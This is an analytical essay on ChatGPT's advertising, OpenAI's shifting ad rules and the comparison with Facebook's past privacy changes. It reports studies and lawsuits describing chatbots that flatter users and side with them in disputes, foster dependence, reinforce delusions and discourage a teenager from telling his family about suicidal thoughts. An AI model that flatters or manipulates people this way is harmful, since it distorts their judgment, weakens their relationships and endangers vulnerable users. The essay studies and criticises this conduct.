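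A company can keep its promise about time spent and still pursue daily users. If someone replaces one hour-long session a week with a five-minute chat every day, their weekly time on ChatGPT falls from 60 minutes to 35, but the number of days they use it rises from one to seven. The 5% goal therefore did not break the rule on time spent, and OpenAI adopted that rule as an advertising principle only in January 2026.

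Return visits are an ambiguous measure of a product's value because people go back to both good dictionaries and slot machines. To tell these kinds of use apart, OpenAI would need to know whether people were glad of the habit months later.

### What flattery does to judgment

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the writer behaved badly in every case. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

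The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Both experiments used seven-point scales for the results below.

| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
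|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers about 9% higher for quality. They described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical AI. This fits Hitzig's concern that users believe they are talking to something with no agenda, although here the bias was towards the user rather than a seller.

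The effects may look larger than they would in ordinary use, because in the live experiment the researchers told the comparison AI to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" rather than give balanced advice. Some of the gap could come from people losing confidence after harsh criticism, and people may have preferred the flattering AI partly because it didn't criticize them. The experiment also measured people's stated intentions right after one conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, which again found that a single conversation could make people less willing to repair a conflict.

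Longer studies suggest the appeal of sycophantic AI can last. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people through three weeks of conversations. Those who used a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their offline social lives.

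Another experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how much an AI tried to form a relationship with the user, which overlaps with flattery. A relationship-seeking AI raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 percentage points (plausible range 3.2 to 8.5). A single exposure had no effect a month later, so repetition seems to matter. The effect was strongest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. If flattery works the same way, the most habit-forming version could be milder than HH, and users might not complain about it.

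### Whether heavy use creates dependence

MIT and OpenAI jointly ran the largest trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

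People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial levels on these measures. The coefficient for emotional dependence was 0.10, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so a bad month might have made someone lonelier and also led them to use it more.

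The randomised parts of the study gave less alarming results. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text, but they were less dependent at the end once the researchers had adjusted for time spent. That adjustment could hide some harm, because the voice might harm people by keeping them talking for longer. Average dependence was also low at the start, at 1.45 out of 5, and most people used ChatGPT too briefly to resemble someone who talks to it for hours every night.

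Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it could not show what would have happened without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either talking to Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or doing an activity without AI. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

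*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, another companion service, over a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, which the study linked to spending less time with other people. However, it did not assign anyone to use a companion. The study also corrected statistically for the people who dropped out, but such corrections cannot fully make up for missing people.

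Together, the experiments provide good evidence that flattery can distort judgment and make people want to return, but weaker evidence that using a chatbot causes lasting dependence in most people. The average results could still hide serious effects on a few people, and nobody could ethically run a trial that tried to make vulnerable people dependent.

### From dependence to disclosure and ads

There is much less evidence that dependence leads people to confide more. Some women interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues said a feeling of intimacy had drawn them into sharing details, but feeling at ease in a conversation is not the same as depending on it. In the MIT trial, people assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Although the trial tested whether confiding affects dependence rather than the reverse, its result suggests that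 the two don't necessarily rise together.

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, so even if Arizona is right, those disclosures should not affect which ads ChatGPT shows. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations by agreeing with people, partly because longer conversations produce more data, according to the Miami Herald.

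The more questions people ask ChatGPT, the more answers OpenAI can put ads under. But its rule on sensitive topics should keep ads out of the most intense conversations, so the ad income from a dependent user would have to come from their questions about everyday topics, such as recipes and running shoes. No outsider has measured how often this happens.

### Signs of crisis among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people showed signs of serious distress in ChatGPT in a given week and reports how an update to GPT-5 changed the model's replies. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

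| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Score on difficult tests, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 50% to 97% |

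These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to detect because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if nobody were ill. It could also miss people who hide their distress.

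The improvements concern ChatGPT's replies, not their effects on users. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians but decided for itself which replies counted as undesired. Psychiatrists and psychologists found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

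Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory tested it with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, praised its specific advice but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. These conversations matter particularly because people who become attached to a chatbot tend to have them.

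### Case reports, lawsuits and causation

Clinicians use "chatbot psychosis", the term Hitzig mentions, loosely for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but it is not a formal diagnosis. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had encouraged her, but she had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. A case report like this can show that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but not whether the person would have stayed well without the chatbot or how common such cases are.

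Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to investigate, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some crises would coincide with its use even if it had no effect. Researchers could estimate its effect by comparing the rate of new psychosis among similar people who did and did not use it heavily, or before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

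One of the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The lawsuit alleges that this fault caused his death, but OpenAI's acknowledgment doesn't establish that it did.

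On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. This allegation closely resembles Hitzig's account of engagement and flattery. The states also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

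OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep working with experts to improve them (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune noted that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

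The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally concern whether a company misled the public or treated it unfairly. They may be able to win by proving that OpenAI made false claims about safety, so a verdict against the company could leave unresolved whether ChatGPT caused any particular psychosis or death.

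## Advertising pressure and the comparison with Facebook

OpenAI was pursuing daily users before it had any ads, and Hitzig expects advertising to add to that pressure. In the essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that OpenAI was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" and gave Facebook as the example of where such incentives lead.

The forecast could come true even if everyone at OpenAI acts in good faith. Any rule that limits what data the company uses, where ads appear or how many people see them costs OpenAI the extra revenue it would earn without the rule. Suppose dropping a rule would raise ad revenue by 10%. Keeping it would cost $100 million a year when ads bring in $1 billion, and $5 billion a year if they grow to $50 billion, even though the reasons for the rule are the same.

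### What each rule costs

Advertising revenue over a year is the product of four numbers:

revenue = users × messages per user × share of messages with an ad × revenue per ad

OpenAI's rules hold down all four.

| Term | Rules that limit it |
|---|---|
| Users | No ads for accounts identified as under 18 or for subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans; free users can turn ads off |
| Messages per user | No optimising for time spent, though OpenAI may still try to bring people back more often |
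| Share of messages with an ad | No ads near sensitive topics or in Temporary Chats |
| Revenue per ad | Ads stay labelled and outside the answer; users can turn personalisation off; advertisers get no chats |

Because the terms multiply, small changes compound. Raising each of the four terms by 10% would raise revenue by about 46% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.46).

The rule that keeps ads out of answers may cost OpenAI more revenue than its other ad rules. In the book experiments, active persuasion worked more than twice as well as placement alone, and advertisers would presumably pay a lot for such persuasion.

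OpenAI can also raise much more revenue without breaking any of its principles, because none of them limits the number of ads. In March, about 85% of people on the Free and Go plans were eligible to see ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026). The company has also left open putting ads on more of its paid plans, as *ChatGPT Shows Ads* pointed out. While it has this much room, the company has little need to loosen its stricter rules. The pressure to loosen them should increase once it has used up that room and still wants to grow.

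### How much the ads earn

ChatGPT's ad revenue has grown fast. Six weeks after the launch, its annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) passed $100 million, according to Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. It had reached $1 billion by 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put it at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. The $2 billion figure may be a better guide to a normal month. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the higher pace will last.

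OpenAI has actually collected much less. If the run rate rose steadily between those dates and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will bring in roughly $0.9 billion in 2026.

OpenAI had hoped for more. SiliconANGLE reported a target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of the year. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, recalled that the company had projected the same amount for its first year of advertising and $100 billion for its fifth. He calculated that OpenAI would miss the fifth-year projection by $67 billion even if it grew as fast as Google did in its first five years of selling ads this way. Google and Facebook also had an easier start because businesses were only beginning to move their advertising online, while OpenAI has to take much of its business from them.

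MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies were complaining publicly about the poor performance of ChatGPT ads days before the August announcement. Finer targeting and more detailed reports are obvious ways to win over dissatisfied advertisers, and both would put pressure on OpenAI's rules about data.

#### Revenue per user

In August OpenAI counted more than 1 billion weekly users, so a run rate of $3 billion comes to at most $3 per user a year. If the count has since risen to 1.2 billion, the figure is $2.50. The average is higher for users who see ads, because the count includes people who never do, such as most subscribers.

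Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024. About 3.35 billion people used at least one of its apps each day that December, so it earned about $48 a person. Counting weekly users instead would lower that figure a little, but the gap with OpenAI would still be very wide. If OpenAI earned as much from each of a billion users, ads would bring in nearly as much as its whole business does now.

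OpenAI could face pressure from advertising even if it earns little from each user. Facebook made the privacy changes Hitzig criticises in 2009, when its revenue was $777.2 million. It ended that year with about 360 million monthly users, so it earned about $2.20 per user.

#### The need for money

OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reported that in October the company had expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round before a planned stock market listing in 2027. *OpenAI’s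 Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026).

OpenAI is not about to run out of money. A source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Ads make up only about 6% of its revenue, so they cannot soon close the gap between what it takes in and what it spends. If OpenAI loosened a rule to earn 10% more from ads, it would bring in another $300 million a year, enough to cover less than three days of this year's cash burn.

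Still, investors buying shares in a listing pay for expected growth, and advertising is one of the growing parts of OpenAI's business. When reporters asked about the flat revenue in December, the company said advertising was "scaling rapidly". Simo predicted that ads would remain a minority of revenue. For that to be true with ads at $100 billion a year, OpenAI would have to earn more than $100 billion from everything else, over twice what it earns from those sources today.

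### Facebook's promise of a vote

Facebook's experiment with voting began after a dispute that was partly about advertising. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service to claim broad and permanent rights over what users posted. According to Medzini, the company asserted that it could use a person's name and image for any purpose, including advertising. About 150,000 users joined a protest group. Cramer (2009) wrote in *Facebook Is… Asking Users to Set Company Policy* that Facebook withdrew the new terms within a day of the outcry.

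Facebook (2009) announced on 26 February that users would own their content and could comment and vote on the rules governing the service. So Hitzig is right that it promised both control and votes. From the start, however, a vote would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users took part, and product decisions were exempt. Later changes would go to a vote only if enough people commented on them. Facebook set that threshold at 7,000 people, according to *A Democracy called Facebook?*.

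Facebook held three votes, none of which came close to 30%.

| Vote | Proposal | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New principles and terms | About 600,000 | About 60 million | About three-quarters in favour; adopted |
| June 2012 | Revised terms and data policy | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% against; adopted |
| December 2012 | An end to voting, and more sharing of data between Facebook's services | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88% against; adopted |

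During the June 2012 vote, a commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute called the process a farce and noted that Facebook had notified only the roughly 2 million people who followed its site governance page. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* put turnout at 0.04%. Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the December vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, but turnout was still below 0.1%. Poor publicity therefore explains only part of the failure. Most people probably did not care enough to vote on a data policy, and anyone designing a similar scheme for ChatGPT would have to account for that.

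Facebook gave its own reasons for ending the votes. Schrage (2012), a company vice-president, wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that Facebook had grown from 200 million to more than 900 million users, had gone public and now answered to regulators who audited it. In November, in a proposal quoted by the blogger Dash (2012), the company added that the system had rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality". That complaint had some basis, since campaigners could force a vote by collecting 7,000 comments of any kind.

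Hitzig is right that Facebook eliminated the votes. Facebook's rules allowed this because turnout was so low that the vote was only advisory. Still, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the existing arrangement, and EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) reported that privacy groups had asked Facebook to withdraw the plan.

### The privacy changes and the FTC

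Hitzig also wrote that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had "found" that Facebook's privacy changes did the opposite of what the company said. The changes she means began on 8 December 2009, less than ten months after Facebook promised users votes. As the table shows, users did not get to vote on these changes.

Facebook made six kinds of information public: people's names, profile pictures, genders, friend lists, networks and the pages they followed. Users had been able to hide much of this from at least some audiences. Facebook overrode the choices of about 586,000 people who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile, and about 2.5 million who had hidden their profile picture from people who searched for them. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), the company guided every user through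 screens that promised "more control" without adequately explaining what users would lose.

Facebook did give users some real new control by introducing a privacy setting for each post on the same screens. A user could now hide a holiday photo from colleagues, but could no longer hide which political groups they followed. Facebook soon let users hide their friend lists again, but the FTC alleged that it put the setting where few people would find it.

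Hitzig's word "found" is too strong, and "alleged" would be more accurate. The FTC announced its charges in November 2011 together with a settlement, which became final in August 2012. Facebook did not admit the charges, and no court ruled on whether they were true. Commissioner Thomas Rosch dissented, partly because the settlement allowed Facebook to expressly deny the allegations. But the complaint quotes Facebook's own screens and policies at length, and there is little doubt that the company made public information that users had hidden. The rest of Hitzig's sentence therefore needs very little change.

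Hitzig leaves out the part of the FTC's complaint against Facebook that most closely resembles her fears about ChatGPT. In its 2008 privacy policy, Facebook said it might show someone an ad for a film because of a favourite film on their profile, but added "we don't tell the movie company who you are". OpenAI now makes almost the same promise about conversations. The FTC alleged that from at least September 2008 until May 2010, Facebook often sent advertisers the ID number of a user who clicked on an ad. The advertiser could use this number to look up the person's name and link it to the traits the ad had targeted. If it had aimed an ad at 23-year-old men who were interested in men and liked a certain prescription drug, it could learn that a particular man fitted the description.

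In April 2010, while Facebook was still leaking user IDs to advertisers, an employee wrote on the company's blog that it never gave them names or other information about people who clicked on ads. Facebook may have broken this promise through careless design rather than to earn more money. Browsers then routinely sent websites the address of the page a visitor had come from, and Facebook's page addresses contained the user's ID. OpenAI could make a similar mistake, and strict rules about what advertisers are allowed to see would not prevent it.

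The 2012 order required Facebook to get people's consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo outside privacy audits for 20 years, but it did not include a fine. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order, mainly by misleading people about how much of their data other apps could get through their friends. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had asked people for phone numbers to protect their accounts and then used the numbers for advertising. The penalty was by far the largest the FTC had imposed for a privacy violation, but it was less than a month of Facebook's revenue.

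### Did advertising cause it?

Hitzig's last claim about Facebook is that all this happened "gradually under pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement above all else". Of her claims about Facebook, this one matters most for her forecast and has the least support in the documents. None of the eight counts in the FTC's 2012 complaint concerns engagement. "Gradually" fits the ten years from the first promise to the penalty, but not the changes of December 2009, which overrode people's settings almost at once.

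There are good reasons to suspect that advertising played a part in Facebook's decision to end user voting. Ads brought in about 98% of its revenue in 2009, so almost any decision that increased revenue did so through ads. Revenue then grew nearly fivefold in two years. The vote that abolished user voting came seven months after Facebook's stock market debut, in a year when its shares had fallen partly because of concern about ad and revenue growth, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). BBC's *Few vote on Facebook data changes* (2012) reported that the same package let Facebook share more data between its services, which could help to target ads. Future votes might have hindered that.

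Facebook's November 2009 policy already allowed it to choose ads using information that people had hidden from other users, so it did not need to make profiles public to use them for advertising. Making friend lists public made people easier to find, gave outside apps more data and helped Facebook compete with Twitter, where nearly everything was public. All of these could bring in more users, which would eventually increase ad revenue, but a company funded by subscriptions might have wanted the same growth.

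The phone numbers are the clearest case of advertising pressure. Facebook collected them for another purpose, then used them for advertising, where they were obviously valuable. No comparable evidence links advertising to the privacy changes of 2009 or the end of the votes. Internal estimates of the extra ad revenue would be strong evidence, as would a comparison with similar networks that did not depend on ads, though Facebook had few close equivalents. The public record shows that Facebook had a motive and weakened its promises while its advertising business grew, but not how much of the weakening would have happened anyway.

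### How far the comparison carries over to OpenAI

Like the early Facebook, OpenAI offers a free service to a very large number of people, holds personal information about them and uses it to choose ads. It also wrote its own advertising principles and can revise them. It has hired people who know Facebook's methods, including David Dugan, a former Meta executive who took charge of its advertising sales in March.

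In one respect, OpenAI's users have less protection than Facebook's had in 2009. Facebook promised its users a vote that could bind the company, although a binding result was unlikely in practice. OpenAI has never offered its users a vote on advertising, so it could loosen its rules without first having to abolish one.

OpenAI and Facebook differ most in their sources of revenue. Facebook depended almost completely on ads, while OpenAI gets about 94% of its revenue from other sources and has more than 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu. If ads earned less than expected, OpenAI could focus on subscriptions or sales to businesses, an option Facebook did not have.

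People can also leave ChatGPT more easily than Facebook. Someone who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, so a rival had to attract whole groups of people at once. Google launched a rival network in 2011, attracted 40 million users within months and closed it to the public in 2019. A ChatGPT user can try another chatbot without persuading anyone else to switch, and some competitors have no ads. The conversation archive makes leaving harder, because a new chatbot would not have what the user told ChatGPT about their allergies, job or divorce. Forlini reports that Google's latest model is already taking market share, so OpenAI cannot assume that its users will stay. But competing costs money, which could make OpenAI more eager for ad revenue.

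Regulators are watching more closely than they were in 2009. European law already seems to be keeping personalised ads out of ChatGPT in much of Europe, and several US states are suing OpenAI over other matters. In its complaint against Facebook, the FTC also treated it as unfair to apply looser privacy rules, without users' informed consent, to information they had already handed over. If OpenAI did the same with years of old chats, it would invite the same charge. A settlement is not a court precedent, but OpenAI's lawyers will know about it. A fine might not deter the company, since Facebook continued to grow after paying $5 billion.

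Together, these differences make OpenAI less likely to repeat Facebook's history while ads remain a small part of its business. But most of the differences could shrink, since advertising could become a larger share of revenue, people could become more attached to their archives, and rivals could introduce their own ads.

### When trust would outweigh the extra revenue

OpenAI answers the incentive argument by saying that losing people's trust would cost it more than looser rules could earn. It calls protecting that trust its "North Star", and in August it said its measures of trust had remained strong as it expanded the ads, although it did not publish them. The argument makes commercial sense because people who stop trusting ChatGPT may cancel a subscription, switch to a competitor or confide less, and the archive would then be less useful for choosing ads.

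A simple calculation shows when this works. Let a be the share of revenue that comes from ads, and g the rise in ad revenue from loosening a rule. If each user who leaves takes an equal share of all revenue with them, the company breaks even when it loses this fraction of its users:

break-even loss = (g × a) ÷ (1 + g × a)

Suppose that looser rules would raise ad revenue by a fifth, as the archive did in the invented mattress auction. At OpenAI, where ads make up about 6% of revenue, losing 1.2% of users would cancel the gain. If ads made up half of its revenue, that threshold would rise to about 9%. For a company that earned all its revenue from ads, as Facebook nearly did, it would be almost 17%. By this reckoning, OpenAI has a much stronger reason to protect trust than Facebook had, but that reason weakens as ads' share of its revenue grows.

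Assuming that each user is worth the same understates OpenAI's incentive to loosen its ad rules, though. Ads go mostly to people who pay nothing, and most subscribers never see them. If a looser rule drove away only free users, OpenAI would lose their ad revenue but no subscriptions, so its break-even loss would be 17%, the same as for a company funded entirely by ads. But some of those free users might have subscribed later, and subscribers might worry that the change would reach their own plan, so the true figure is probably between 17% and the one that assumes equal value.

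Google put trust ahead of ad targeting in 2017, when it stopped scanning Gmail messages to choose ads. Its advertising business was larger than ever, but it also wanted to reassure companies that paid for its email service. Google gave up less than it might seem, because it could still use other data to personalise the ads in Gmail.

People also have to notice a change before they can punish a company for it. Facebook's users saw the new terms in February 2009, and the company backed down within a day of the outcry. But the leak of user IDs to advertisers lasted at least 20 months, because nobody could see it on the page. Even when people did notice changes later in 2009, Facebook did not lose many users, and it passed 900 million in 2012.

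OpenAI would probably face a similar outcry if someone proved that ChatGPT had begun to recommend sponsored products in its answers. It would be far harder to spot a small change in how much weight the ad system gives to old chats about grief or debt. The user would just see a different labelled mattress ad, while the extra revenue would show up in OpenAI's next quarterly figures.

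## How OpenAI's advertising rules have fared since February 2026

Hitzig expected the first ads in ChatGPT to follow OpenAI's rules and feared that later ones would not. Almost ten months after the launch, there is no public proof that OpenAI has broken any of its five principles. But it has loosened several narrower rules it set for the test in February, two of them as early as April.

OpenAI made only some of its promises permanent. It ended its 9 February post by saying that answers would always stay independent, conversations private and people in control of their experience. It presented other limits, such as showing ads only to logged-in adults, as conditions of a test. It also said it would add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads over time. The day after the launch, Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, called the ads "harmless enough" but thought this last statement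 left a very large loophole.

### What changed, and when

The changelog of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists seven revisions between April and November. The company announced its expansion abroad in posts such as *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The trade press reported other changes. In April, AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reported a change that OpenAI had not announced. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reported that OpenAI told users about its marketing cookies by email. State of Brand's *OpenAI Just Opened ChatGPT Ads to Everyone* (2026) gives the date for self-service buying. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reported on 5 October that OpenAI had confirmed a test of ads shown while users wait.

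The table gives only the latest possible date for three of the advertisers' tools. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) described a campaign from June that paid by the click, and mentioned customer lists and the tracking pixel in August.

"Breaks" in the table means a change contradicts something OpenAI had told users, even if OpenAI had stated it only as a condition of the test. "Permitted" means the February post allowed for the change. "Outside" means neither the post nor the five principles cover it.

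| Date in 2026 | Change | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Ads for logged-out users | Breaks | The test was for "logged-in adult users" |
| April | Ads no longer blocked by default near medical, legal and financial advice | Breaks | The February post ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", including health |
| 30 April | Marketing cookies on by default for free accounts | Outside | They promote OpenAI's own products on other platforms |
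| 5 May | Self-service buying in the US, with no minimum spend | Permitted | OpenAI had said it would add ways of buying |
| By June | Payment per click | Permitted | As above |
| July | A list of the health and finance advertisers that OpenAI may approve | Permitted | The February rule on topics limited where ads appear, not who buys them |
| By August | Customer lists | Permitted | OpenAI had promised only to prevent "narrow" targeting, and it set a minimum of 25,000 matched users |
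| By August | Tracking pixel | Outside | The rules limit what advertisers learn from OpenAI, not what OpenAI learns from them |
| October | Ads during image generation | Permitted | OpenAI had said it would add formats |
| 21 October | Expansion to 89 countries | Permitted | OpenAI had said it would expand |
| By late October | Selection by "expected relevance and outcomes", with bids affecting the order | Breaks | OpenAI had said it would show the most relevant ad first |

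None of the three changes marked "breaks" contradicts the wording of the five principles. OpenAI had also said in February that it would "expand responsibly" as its safeguards improved, so a generous reader could treat all three as planned steps in a test. But OpenAI did not correct its February post when it made the changes, so a user who looked up the rules there would have been misinformed.

Some of the permitted changes have made other promises harder to keep. In February OpenAI said it would be deliberate about which advertisers it let in. The pilot's initial minimum spend of $200,000 kept out nearly everyone, but OpenAI cut it to $50,000 and then abolished it. State of Brand counted 600 advertisers in May, and by late October more than 100,000 had run campaigns. OpenAI now relies mostly on automated checks of advertisers, ads and landing pages, and sends some cases to human reviewers.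 If those checks wrongly admitted one advertiser in a thousand, about 100 would have got through.

The marketing cookies fall outside the rules only because OpenAI is the advertiser. OpenAI shares cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners to promote ChatGPT on platforms such as Instagram. A spokesperson said it does not share the content of chats. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that the setting for this sharing was on for two free accounts but not for paying users. Someone who had read in February that advertisers get no personal details might still be surprised that OpenAI was sending their email address to an advertising platform.

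### How the wording changed

OpenAI's help page for users, as it stood in late October, covers much the same ground as the February post.

| Subject | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans | Free and Go users, and logged-out users, whose ads must suit "all audiences" |
| Which ad comes first | The one "most relevant to your chat" | Depends on factors "including relevance and advertiser bids" |
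| Where ads may not appear | Near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | Near "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics" |
| Cost of refusing ads on the Free plan | Fewer daily messages | Fewer daily messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation and deep research |
| What advertisers never receive | Chats, chat history, memories or personal details | The same, with name, email, precise location and IP address listed |
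| Influence on answers | None | None |

The promise about answers has not changed, and the one about advertisers' access to data has become more specific. The other four now protect users less.

In February, an OpenAI spokesperson said the next round of ad testing would include logged-out users, but gave no date. When the ads appeared in April, OpenAI's website still said that logged-out users would not see any during the initial phase. OpenAI may have considered that phase over, since it had announced the "next phase" of the pilot on 26 March. AdExchanger's source had seen two ads, for Canva and JobCopilot, while asking for advice on her résumé. OpenAI declined to comment to AdExchanger. By May, advertisers could reach logged-out users in the United States, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

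Showing ads to logged-out users also opened a gap in the protection of minors. OpenAI promises not to show ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no such account, so OpenAI can now show them ads without breaking the promise as written, although those ads should be suitable for all ages.

Under the February wording, money did not affect which ad a user saw first. In the invented mattress auction, company B's ad was more relevant, so under that rule it would come first whatever company A offered. Once bids count, if the auction uses only the current chat, A could overtake B's score of 2.4 by raising its bid from $4 to $5 (5 × 0.5 = 2.5).

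It is easy to miss that users who refuse ads also lose tools, which the February post did not mention. The post may have left this out for brevity. If OpenAI added the restriction later, it made refusing ads less attractive without breaking its principle that there will always be a way to avoid them.

### Health questions and the ban on sensitive topics

The most important wording change was from "health" to "personal health". OpenAI called its April decision to stop blocking medical, legal and financial advice by default "a more precise approach". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that the February post still contained the old rule, although OpenAI had updated the post three times.

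There is a reasonable case for the narrower rule, because a ban covering all health topics would block ads for someone comparing electric toothbrushes, who is unlikely to be harmed by a toothbrush ad. Under the version of 20 November, OpenAI's system checks what a conversation is about, whether the subject is central to it and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation, so a passing mention does not necessarily rule out an ad.

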